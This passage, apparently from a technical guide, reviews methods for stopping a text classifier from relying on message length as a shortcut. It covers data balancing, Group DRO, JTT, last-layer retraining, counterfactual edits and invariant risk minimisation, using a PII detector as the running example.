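Baillargeon and Lamontagne tried two repairs on the reviews in which they had linked length to sentiment. First, they deleted every training review whose length occurred in only one class. At 50% overlap on Amazon, for example, they kept only the reviews between 60 and 125 tokens. Second, they lengthened reviews in the short class by inserting about 15 blanks for every 100 tokens, and shortened reviews in the long class by replacing pairs of neighbouring words with a single blank. They then used the language model RoBERTa to fill each blank with a word. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test sets.

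| Dataset and overlap | No repair | Reviews dropped | Reviews rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 80% | 87.7% | 95.4% | 90.4% |
| Amazon, 50% | 70.3% | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Amazon, 25% | 60.0% | 94.7% | 69.2% |
| Amazon, 0% | 53.2% | not possible | 62.8% |
| Yelp, 80% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 86.6% |
| Yelp, 50% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 73.9% |
| Yelp, 25% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 79.1% |
| Yelp, 0% | 56.0% | not possible | 69.0% |

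Dropping reviews restored almost all the lost accuracy. At 25% overlap on Amazon, all the remaining training reviews had 70 to 85 tokens, yet the model classified test reviews of every length about as well as one trained on the unaltered data.

A PII team probably would not recover so easily. The Amazon collection has 3.6 million training reviews, so even a narrow range of lengths probably left plenty. Reviewers also express sentiment in much the same way in 80 tokens as in 300, whereas a detector trained only on medium-length messages would see few bare phone numbers and no long letters. This repair would also do nothing for the 10,000 messages if both classes covered the same range of lengths. The harmless class has some long messages and the PII class has some short ones, so the problem is their proportions, which subsampling or reweighting has to correct.

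Rewriting helped less because it changed the lengths only modestly, raising the overlap on Amazon from 50% to 65%, for instance. On Yelp it lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points at 80% overlap, where the original problem was mild, and by a fraction of a point at 50%. Baillargeon and Lamontagne say only that the rewriting mostly preserves the labels, so some reviews may have changed sentiment. The risk of changing a label is greater with PII, since a language model filling in a blank can make a harmless message personal by adding a name, or replace part of an address. The advantage of rewriting is that it still helps somewhat when the classes have no lengths in common. Each accuracy figure comes from a single training run.

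### Large models can memorise the rare messages

A large model can fit every training message, including the heavily weighted ones, without giving up the length rule. It uses length for the aligned messages and memorises the 1,000 exceptions, as the linear classifier did with random noise earlier. Once the loss on every message is close to zero, any weighted average of the losses is also close to zero, so the weights have little further effect on training.

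*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) compared reweighting with subsampling on pictures of celebrities. As models grew larger, worst-group error rose with reweighting but fell with subsampling. A large model trained on subsampled data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for a small model trained with reweighting, although their average errors were almost the same. Subsampling works differently because it removes most of the examples in which the shortcut predicts the correct label, so using the shortcut no longer reduces how much the model has to memorise.

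Reweighting behaves more like subsampling when training stops early, as Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Suppose a team draws 10,000 messages at random, with replacement, giving each of the four groups an equal chance. The detector trains on nearly all of the 500 messages in each conflicting group, several times each, but only about 1,900 of the 4,500 in each aligned group. With more passes, it trains on the rest and has more chances to memorise the exceptions. When Idrissi and colleagues disallowed early stopping and strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points with reweighting and 1.5 points with subsampling.

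### Methods built on groups

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers developed several methods for raising worst-group accuracy and tested them mainly on four datasets. Later work still uses these methods as baselines. Waterbirds consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the species. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. In CivilComments, toxic comments mention race, religion or another identity more often than harmless ones do.

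Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, look for

θ* = arg min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

where the sum covers the n_g training examples in group g. In practice the algorithm gives each group a weight and raises it while that group's loss is high. Reweighting by the formula above gives short messages with PII and long ones without it the same weight of 5 throughout. Group DRO would concentrate on whichever the detector currently handles worse.

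Minimising the maximum group loss is as vulnerable to memorisation as minimising the weighted average. With standard settings, ordinary training and Group DRO both fitted the CelebA training images almost perfectly, and both had 41.1% test accuracy in the worst group. With early stopping, Group DRO reached 88.3% and ordinary training 25.0%. Memorisation harms accuracy most in small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training examples in the group. This term is three times as large for a group of 500 messages as for a group of 4,500.

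Group DRO needs to know the group of every training example, which is expensive if people have to label backgrounds or identities by hand. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, first train an ordinary model briefly and collect the set E of training examples that it gets wrong. They then train a second model to minimise

λ × (sum of losses on E) + (sum of losses on all other examples)

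In the two-input detector, the first model would classify by length and get only the 1,000 conflicting messages wrong. Setting λ to 9 would then balance the four groups. In the four real datasets, the error sets contained 67% to 97% of the worst group's examples, but those examples made up only 2% to 19% of each error set.

JTT still needs group labels for the validation set, the data developers use to compare settings such as λ and training length. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. The validation set can be small, though. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough, but half that number was not.

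In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a model in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with one fitted to a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. They call this Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). They argue that the rest of the network usually contains the right information and that the original last layer puts too much weight on the shortcut. As evidence, they trained a network on pictures of birds whose backgrounds always matched the species. Its worst-group accuracy was 38% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. DFR's worst-group accuracy was within about 3 points of Group DRO's on all four datasets, and higher on two.

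This repair takes little compute for a PII detector, but it works best on messages that the network has not trained on. If the team sets aside half of each conflicting group, it can retrain the last layer on 1,000 messages, 250 from each group, but only 500 conflicting messages remain for the main training. The repair also fails if the earlier layers have lost the information it needs. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer, and that retraining on features from every layer raised worst-group accuracy further.

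### Does simple balancing do as well?

Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods with plain subsampling and reweighting, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
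| Reweighting by group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Subsampling came within 2 points of Group DRO on average and trained about seven times faster. It did clearly worse only on MultiNLI, where 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so the shortcut is minor. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest leaves about 9,000 of 206,000 pairs, which is too much data to lose for such a weak correlation. The length shortcut in the 10,000 messages is much more like the background in Waterbirds, since it applies to every message.

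Ordinary training does far better in this table than in earlier comparisons. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues reported 47.2% for ordinary training and 81.1% for JTT, but here ordinary training scores higher than JTT. A good part of the special methods' apparent gains may therefore come from careful tuning on a validation set with group labels.

Messages are unusually easy to group by length, because a program can count the tokens in each one. A team that suspects length is the shortcut can compute the groups directly, so it has little reason to infer them with JTT. JTT and the groups that UNMASK builds automatically from its rules are more useful when nobody knows what the shortcut is.

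More recent work by Hill and colleagues also supports balancing the data. They asked why retraining a network's last layer sometimes helps even when the retraining set isn't perfectly balanced. They found that retraining helped when the new data was better balanced than the old, but not when the balance was the same. Their experiments did not support the explanation they first suspected, a geometric effect of training on the network's features.

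*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies coresets, which are small subsets chosen to replace a full training set. It compares random subsets containing 40% of the data with subsets of the same size that were as balanced as the data allowed. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy on seven of ten datasets, in one case from 58% to 83%. Worst-group accuracy fell on the other three, including both text datasets, with drops from 77% to 72% on CivilComments and from 61% to 58% on MultiNLI. These losses are modest, but they give a PII team reason to check whether balancing helps on its own data.

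The choice of examples within each group also matters. Dharmasiri and colleagues built small subsets with equal numbers from each group, some using random examples and others using the ones a model found hardest. The hardest examples gave similar or lower worst-group accuracy than random ones. Hard examples are often mislabelled or very unusual, so when a PII team cuts 4,500 messages to 500, choosing at random is safer than keeping the hardest. Keeping the easiest is also risky if the team selects from the whole dataset without regard to groups, because easy examples tend to be aligned and the subset can end up more biased than the original.

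Losing data is itself a problem. *When More is Less* (2023) balanced the rate of disease between hospitals in chest X-ray data so that a model could not use the hospital as a clue. This often helped but sometimes did not, and it helped more consistently when the balanced and unbalanced training sets were the same size.

When very few examples conflict with the spurious correlation, a balanced dataset has to be very small. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained image classifiers on 800 examples, with 8 in each of the smallest groups. A balanced set for DFR would contain at most 32 images. The validation set had 2 images from each of those groups, so one image could change a group's accuracy by 50 points, which made worst-group accuracy unreliable for choosing settings. Methods that use explanations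 of a model's decisions generally outperformed Group DRO and DFR, and the most consistent of them created new, edited examples.

### Can a dataset be too balanced?

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky question the aim of removing every spurious correlation by balancing the data. They start with four short reviews, of which "very good" and "not bad" are favourable and "very bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the sentiment. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then misread "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is praise.

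Balancing pairs of words too would mean adding a copy of each review with the opposite label, after which nothing in the data would indicate what any review means. In general, if the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations while keeping enough of the signal.

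In PII data, a team can balance phone numbers alone by adding enough switchboard numbers. It can't balance the combination of "ring me back on" and a phone number, because half of those messages would have to be harmless, and by definition they contain PII. Length doesn't have this problem, because a message of any length can contain PII or not. So the argument is a reason not to balance everything, but it gives a team no reason to leave a known length difference in its data. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve performance on new data.

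Their second objection is that some correlations are useful defaults. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. One could defend "long emails usually contain PII" in the same way. However, they make an exception for social biases, where acting on the default harms people. A length default similarly harms customers who write short messages.

They would also let a model decline to answer. They gave RoBERTa the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint, and it classified the sentence as praise with 99.99% confidence. They suggest that forcing a model to answer encourages it to guess from whatever correlations it has learned. A PII detector could similarly send a bare string of digits to a reviewer instead of classifying it by message length.

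Schwartz and Stanovsky also suggest replacing large training sets with a few examples given to a capable pretrained model, which would then be exposed to fewer of the annotators' habits. A PII team could do this with a written definition and a dozen messages. They concede that such a model may have learned spurious correlations in pretraining, so the team would still need to run the padding test.

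## How do counterfactual examples help?

Subsampling and reweighting can only use the conflicting messages a team already has, but editing messages can create more. A counterfactual pair is two versions of one message that differ only in a chosen respect, such as whether the message contains PII. If both versions have the same length, a detector can't separate them by length and has to use the wording.

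### Four versions of one message

The message "Call me on 0161 496 0123 after six." has 13 tokens if the detector's tokenizer splits the phone number into seven tokens and keeps every word and punctuation mark whole. If an editor replaces the number with the seven words "the number you already have on file", the message still has 13 tokens, but its label changes because it no longer contains PII.

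The editor then adds the same filler to both versions: "The new version of the app is slow today. The calendar takes a long time to open, and the screen goes white when it loads. Restarting did not help, and neither did clearing the cache. The old version never had this problem on the same tablet." The filler has 52 tokens and contains no personal information, so it makes each version longer without changing its label.

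| Message | Tokens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Call me on 0161 496 0123 after six. | 13 | PII |
| Call me on the number you already have on file after six. | 13 | No PII |
| Call me on 0161 496 0123 after six. The new version of the app … | 65 | PII |
| Call me on the number you already have on file after six. The new version of the app … | 65 | No PII |

At each length, one message has PII and one does not, so P(PII | 13 tokens) = P(PII | 65 tokens) = 0.5. Any rule based on length alone classifies two of the four messages correctly. The lengths also match exactly, whereas balancing by length band can leave differences in length within a band.

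These edits are the sensitivity and invariance tests described earlier, now used as training data. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) used a similar combination of edits. Removing information from the evidence for a claim changed the label, while appending an irrelevant sentence left it unchanged.

Suppose the team gives each of the 10,000 invented messages a partner with the same length and the opposite label. The original long messages, 4,500 with PII and 500 harmless, become 5,000 with PII and 5,000 harmless once their partners are added. The short messages become balanced in the same way, so the length rule's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%.

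Adding a padded copy of every short message balances the long messages, but still only 500 of the 5,000 short ones contain PII. The detector could keep treating short messages as probably harmless, which is the error that exposes people's phone numbers. To correct that, the team also has to trim long messages or insert PII into short ones.

### Making the pairs at scale

To remove PII from a message, a program or a person has to find all of it. If a token-level detector finds each item 90% of the time, independently, it finds every item in a message with three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time, and the other 27% of the supposedly harmless copies would still contain PII. Generated messages avoid this problem if the generator records where it put each item.

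The editor then replaces each item with harmless words or, in a harmless message, inserts an invented item. Swapping one name or number for another also helps, so that the detector doesn't memorise particular ones. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a method of this kind for entity recognition, the task of finding names and similar items in text. The method replaces an item with another of the same type and keeps the new text only if a second model recognises the replacement.

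Next, a program counts the tokens in both versions with the detector's own tokenizer, and the editor adjusts the wording until the counts match. Someone must then check the label again, because adjusting the wording can change more than the length. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) rewrite clinical notes as if a different caregiver had written them. They warn that a model imitating a caregiver who usually records blood pressure may insert a false reading. A language model that turns a chat message into a longer email could similarly add a signature containing a name.

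Finally, the team trains a classifier to tell edited messages from originals. If it does much better than guessing, the editing has introduced patterns that the detector could also learn.

### Shortcuts that editing can create

The phrase "the number you already have on file" could become a shortcut if it appears in thousands of harmless copies and nowhere else. The detector might then miss the address in "Use the number you already have on file, or write to me at 14 Alder Close". The team needs many different replacement phrases, and some should also appear in messages with PII.

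Invented numbers can be just as recognisable. For example, 0161 496 0123 comes from a range that the UK regulator Ofcom reserves for drama. Such numbers are safe to publish, but if every inserted number came from that range, the detector could learn the prefix and miss real numbers. Repeating the same filler text is a milder problem. The filler can't predict the label if it appears equally often with both labels, but the detector may learn to ignore only that filler. In the padding tests on CodeBERT, the effect varied greatly between fillers, which suggests using many different fillers.

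A classifier can also combine marks of editing with length to predict the label. In the fully paired set, 4,500 of the 5,000 long harmless messages are edited copies, compared with 500 of the 5,000 long messages with PII. Among short messages, 500 of the harmless ones and 4,500 of those with PII are edited copies. Neither length nor editing predicts the label by itself, but together they predict it with 90% accuracy, so a length-only baseline would not reveal the problem.

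Such marks exist in real data. Bian and colleagues found trailing spaces in 59% of the functions changed by a security fix in BigVul, a collection of code, compared with 2.3% of unchanged functions. They deleted the spaces before training.

One remedy is to edit both members of a pair. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) have a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate a feature such as length, then rewrite the result to remove the feature. They compare only the two rewrites, so both answers have the model's style. A PII team could have a model remove a phone number from a message and then insert a different one, and train on those two versions.

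### Edits by people and by dictionary

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced the approach for text classifiers in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They paid crowd workers to revise 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The table compares BERT's accuracy when trained on about 3,400 original reviews with its accuracy when trained on about 1,700 originals and their revisions.

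| Test | Original reviews only | Originals and revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Revised film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Tweets | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are the most persuasive because nobody had edited those texts. The revisions worked because they changed the label but left most words alone. A review of a horror film still contained the word "horror" after it was made favourable, so the word appeared with both labels and stopped predicting dislike. The same should apply to length if the edits preserve it, but the workers had no instruction to preserve it, and the study did not test length.

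BERT could also tell revised reviews from originals 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise sentence pairs too, and on those BERT did about as well as always choosing the larger class.

Editing by hand is slow, so Wang and Culotta (2020) automated it in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*. Their program takes the words that most influence a simple sentiment classifier. For each word, it looks for two nearly identical contexts with opposite labels, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". Words with such a pair probably express the sentiment themselves, so the program replaces them with antonyms and reverses the label.

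On full-length film reviews, this raised accuracy on human-edited reviews from 61.5% to 74.4% but lowered it on original reviews from 81.6% to 74.2%. When people chose the words to replace, accuracy was 85.7% on the edited reviews and 77.3% on the originals. Human revisions gave the highest accuracy on both, with 86.9% on the edited reviews and 81.8% on the originals. About 100 well-chosen words gave most of the benefit, and choosing them takes far less work than revising more than 1,000 reviews.

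PII has no antonyms, but a program can recognise many phone numbers and email addresses by their format and replace them with items from a list. The drop in performance on original reviews suggests that crude replacements could make the detector worse on unedited messages.

### When the edits cover too little

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) explain how counterfactual examples can make a model worse. Suppose two kinds of evidence genuinely determine the label, but editors change only one. The other stays the same while the label changes, so it looks as irrelevant as the filler. In a simple linear model, training with the edits gives a larger error than training without them if the edited evidence accounts for less than about 77% of the genuine evidence's total strength in separating the classes.

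The same problem appeared in real edits of sentence pairs. When RoBERTa was trained on 700 pairs and versions of them edited by inserting words, it scored 79% on new insertions but only 55% on edits that added or removed a negation. When it was trained on the same amount of ordinary data, it scored 69% on the negation edits. Using more kinds of edit, with the number of examples fixed, also improved accuracy on MultiNLI.

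The edits also strengthened existing shortcuts, such as the correlation between negation and contradiction in the original sentences. On a test designed to expose reliance on negation, accuracy was 50% after training on the edited data and 58% after training on ordinary data.

In PII detection, counterfactual edits are most likely to weaken the evidence in the wording around an item. If editors always replace the digits and leave "call me on" in place, those words appear equally often with both labels. The detector may learn to ignore them and flag every phone number, including a company switchboard's. Editors should also make pairs that keep the digits and change the words, such as from "call me on" to "our switchboard is". Leaving somebody's address unedited carries less risk. The copy still contains PII, so a correct label can't teach the detector that addresses are harmless.

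Edited data may also be poor value. Joshi and He found that it helped on MultiNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. With more, ordinary data did better. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reached a similar conclusion and found no clear reason to pay crowd workers for edits if writing new examples takes them as long. Both studies measured general accuracy on other datasets. If a PII team collected more ordinary messages the same way as before, the new data would have the same link between length and label, so edits have an advantage for that team that these experiments did not measure.

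### Edits by language models

Language models have made it much easier to edit examples. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) looked for two-word phrases that predict the label in SNLI. "Nobody is", for example, appeared only in contradictions. For each pair containing such a phrase, the language model gpt-5-mini edited the other sentence until the label changed. Román Jaimes kept an edited pair only if gpt-5-mini and a second model both approved it. In the resulting test set, "nobody is" appears equally often with contradiction and with its opposite.

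The main measure was the share of pairs in which a small model, ELECTRA, labelled both versions correctly. Training on 14,631 originals and their edited versions raised this share from 63.5% to 81.0%, but accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. When Román Jaimes mixed in an equal number of ordinary examples and drew a new set for each pass, the gain stayed the same and accuracy on ordinary SNLI was 88.4%. A PII team should likewise keep plenty of unedited messages in training. The 81.0% figure may be optimistic, because the same pipeline produced the training and test edits, and ELECTRA could have learned patterns specific to that pipeline.

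Bharadwaj and colleagues tested edits that changed length directly, along with four other features such as jargon and vagueness. They fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was always the worse one. Averaged over the five features, the models' disagreement with people's choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed.

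Always marking the longer answer as worse could teach a model to prefer short answers, much as the newer reward models described earlier penalised correct answers with padding. A PII team would make the same mistake if it padded only harmless messages. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) avoid a fixed preference by including pairs that should tie. In some of their other pairs, they change a quality that matters, such as factual accuracy, and mark the better answer as preferred. Because this edit can also change the length by accident, they attach the same two answers to an unrelated question, which neither answers, and train the model to score them equally. Average accuracy on the same general benchmark rose by up to 5.4%.

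For PII, the natural pair is a message and its padded copy. Srivastava and colleagues also keep only the pairs that a model trained on the original data misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, which would leave a PII team fewer labels to check.

### Code before and after a repair

Bian and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on length. They also trained on pairs of flawed and repaired functions, like those in their padding tests. Software projects keep both versions, so nobody has to write the edits. CodeBERT correctly scored the flawed version higher in only 42% of the study's 564 test pairs, and in only 26% of the pairs where the repair made the function more than 15% longer.

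The study's method, CFVul, first splits each function into overlapping windows, so that it reads the whole function instead of only the beginning. It combines the windows into one representation and gives the classifier the function's length as a separate input. For each training pair, it adds the loss

ln(1 + e^(−d))

where d is the flawed version's score minus the repaired version's. This loss falls as d rises, so training pushes the flawed version's score above the other. Both versions receive the same length input in this comparison. In use, CFVul has only one version of a function. It replaces the true length with 32 lengths drawn from the training data and averages the 32 resulting probabilities.

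The table shows how often each method ranked a pair correctly, its AUROC on functions of similar length, and the correlation between length and score among sound functions.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly | AUROC at similar length | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 41.9% | 0.670 | 0.85 |
| CodeBERT, loss weighted by length band | 39.2% | 0.667 | 0.86 |
| CodeBERT, Group DRO over length bands | 44.1% | 0.623 | 0.58 |
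| CFVul | 59.4% | 0.675 | 0.67 |
| CFVul without the pair loss | 39.0% | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| CFVul with the true length in use | 39.4% | 0.674 | 0.88 |

CFVul ranked the pairs best, but only with both the pair loss and the substituted lengths. Giving both versions the same length input during training made little difference, as the result was 59.0% when each kept its own. CFVul was no better than CodeBERT at telling flawed functions from sound ones of similar length, so the gain came mainly from weaker reliance on length. It still relied on length to some extent, since adding real comments to a flawed function raised its score in about 74% of the 133 padding tests, compared with 98% for CodeBERT.

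The comparison is limited because the weighting and Group DRO baselines group functions only by length band, without separating flawed functions from sound ones. They therefore do not test balancing by both label and length, which would suit the 10,000 messages. The main results also come from a single training run for each method.

In an experiment on BigVul, pairs helped without a special loss. BigVul's training set contains the repaired versions of 98% of the flawed functions as ordinary examples of sound code. CodeBERT ranked 60% of pairs correctly when trained on the full set and 48% when the researchers removed the repaired versions. PrimeVul, the dataset behind the table, also contains 78% of the repaired versions, but CodeBERT did badly there. The link between length and flaws is much stronger in PrimeVul, and its 4,354 training pairs are a small part of 184,427 functions. A few correctly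 labelled pairs may therefore have little effect on a strong shortcut.

### From code to personal data

An organisation that keeps both original and redacted messages has a similar supply of ready-made pairs, but training on them without matching their lengths could strengthen the length shortcut. Deleting an address removes PII and shortens the message, which fits the rule that long messages contain PII. Code repairs differ because they usually make a function longer, which contradicts the rule that long functions have flaws. Redacting with black bars or "[REDACTED]" would add a placeholder shortcut, so the team would have to replace the deleted text with ordinary words of equal token length.

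A correct ranking is also not enough for a PII detector. It could score a message containing PII 0.9 and its harmless copy 0.8, which is the right order, but still flag both. Training therefore needs the ordinary loss on each message as well as the pair loss, as in CFVul, and the team should count the pairs in which the detector classifies both messages correctly.

In other respects, PII should be easier to detect than security flaws. A security flaw may depend on one missing check or on code outside the function, whereas a phone number and the words that explain it are usually in the message. This makes the content cue stronger, so a PII detector that stops relying on length should lose less accuracy than CFVul did, whose AUROC over all functions was 0.806, down from CodeBERT's 0.836.

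### Cost and coverage

Balancing existing data takes little work, but it relies on having enough conflicting messages in the collection. If they made up 1% of the 10,000 messages instead of 10%, each would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would fall from 3,600 to about 400. Feder and colleagues prove that counterfactual augmentation can have better error guarantees than reweighting, provided the edits are accurate. Edits can also supply the missing label in a length band that has only one, for example by giving each of the 30 pasted records a harmless partner of the same length.

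The alternative is to find more real conflicting messages. Suppose the team wants 4,000 more short messages with PII. If 10% of short messages contain PII, people must label about 40,000 to find them, which takes 111 hours at ten seconds each. Inserting PII into 4,000 short harmless messages is faster only if each edit takes less than 100 seconds. Kaushik and colleagues' workers needed about five minutes per film review, at $0.65 each. At that pace, the edits would take 333 hours, but inserting a phone number should be much faster than reversing a review. If only 1% of short messages contained PII, the search would take 1,111 hours, and editing would be faster even at five minutes per message.

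When a language model writes the edits, most of the remaining work is checking them. Reading 4,000 edited messages at ten seconds each takes about 11 hours, plus the time to correct the failures. Generated edits are therefore useful when real exceptions are rare, but the team should set aside some real exceptions for testing. If the test set were made by the same editing process, a detector could score well by recognising the edits.

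## Can the training objective or the model's design remove the shortcut?

Balancing and editing change the training data. Developers can instead keep the data and change the loss, so that relying on length no longer lowers it, or change the detector's design so that length is harder to use. Four common changes to the loss are invariant risk minimisation, adversarial training, a product of experts and invariance penalties.

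### Comparing sources instead of pooling them

Developers usually pool and shuffle data from different sources before training. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that this discards useful information. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The difference suggests that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow, but shuffling leaves only the average. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the sources separate, as "environments", and looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

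That problem is hard to solve directly, so in practice developers minimise

Σ over e of [ R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where R_e(f) is the detector's average loss in environment e. The second term measures whether multiplying all the detector's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the detector is too confident there or not confident enough. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

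Suppose length agrees with the PII label in 70% of one office's messages and 90% of another's. A detector that uses only length does best on the pooled messages by treating length as 80% reliable, which is too confident for the first office and too cautious for the second. The derivative in IRM's penalty is 0.14 for the first office and −0.14 for the second, so with λ = 100 the penalties add up to 3.8. A detector that uses only a content cue, right 75% of the time in both offices, has no penalty. Ordinary training would still select the length detector, because its loss summed over the offices is 1.00, compared with 1.12 for the content detector. IRM would select the content detector, because the penalty raises the length detector's total to 4.8.

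### Nine tests of IRM

Grunenwald and colleagues compared IRM with ordinary training on three tasks: judging whether a book review is helpful, sorting news into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. For each task, they created a shortcut in three ways, through the label, a hidden common cause or selection. All the tests used the frozen DistilBERT and linear classifier described earlier. In the label and selection tests, the shortcut agreed with the label for 70% of the examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. They reversed the shortcut for the final test.

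| Task | Origin of the shortcut | Familiar data: ordinary | Familiar data: IRM | Reversed: ordinary | Reversed: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Label | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Books | Common cause | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Books | Selection (star rating) | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| News | Label | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| News | Common cause | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
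| News | Selection (length) | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Plots | Label | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Plots | Common cause | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Plots | Selection (length) | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

The shortcut in the last row is length, according to the paper's appendices. The researchers kept only the shortest and longest quarters of the plot descriptions, selected so that most of the long ones were romances and most of the short ones were thrillers. The reversed test contained only short romances and long thrillers. IRM raised accuracy on that test from 20.9% to 70.1% but lowered it by 7.8 points on familiar data.

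Part of IRM's gain of about 49 points probably depends on wrong labels. The 20.9% for ordinary training is close to its score with 20% of the labels wrong. With correct labels, ordinary training reached 54% and IRM reached 70.7%, a gain of about 17 points. On news, where length was also the shortcut, the gain was 8 points.

The researchers also chose λ based on accuracy on reversed data. A PII team could do the same only if it had already collected enough conflicting messages. The common-cause rows are less reliable than the others because a second table in the paper, averaged over several settings, shows ordinary training outperforming IRM in every common-cause test.

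### When IRM fails

IRM cannot remove a shortcut that is equally strong in every environment, so applying IRM to two random halves of the 10,000 messages would give the same result as ordinary training. In the experiments, IRM generally did better when the environments differed more.

IRM may also need the share of each class to be the same across channels. If 95% of emails and 5% of chats contain PII, the best classifier for email is not the best one for chat, even when both use the same content cue. Balancing the labels within each channel fixes this, but in the earlier example it also removes the link between length and PII, leaving no shortcut for IRM to remove.

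IRM can also remove useful information when the shortcut carries meaning. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into favourable film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into unfavourable ones. With ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 18.6 points. A strong IRM penalty (λ = 100) reduced this drop to 4.9 points but lowered overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. The 4.9-point average combines two opposite effects, since misleading names lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on unfavourable reviews and raised it by 5.1 on favourable ones. Because length and content overlap in real messages, a PII team should also check each group separately.

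IRM worked better on a more natural shortcut, the correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. The researchers resampled the biographies to strengthen the correlation. When they reversed it, IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%. The gain was largest for similar professions, which are harder to tell apart by wording.

All these experiments used a frozen encoder, whereas developers usually fine-tune the whole model. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, fine-tuned BERT on sentence pairs and found much smaller gains. In a toy problem, IRM raised accuracy on reversed data from 0% to 100%. When they added artificial marker words to real sentence pairs, IRM raised accuracy from 79.2% to 83.5%, while a model trained without the markers scored 88.9%. For two shortcuts already present in the data, IRM gained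 2.5 and 1.5 points on conflicting examples, but for the first it also lost 6 points on aligned examples. In further experiments with less data, some runs fell to near-random accuracy.

The difference may come from fine-tuning, the strength of the content cue, or both. BERT could classify most of these pairs from their meaning, so ordinary training relied less on the shortcut and IRM had less to correct. A PII detector with clear labels and recognisable phone numbers is probably closer to this case than to the film plots.

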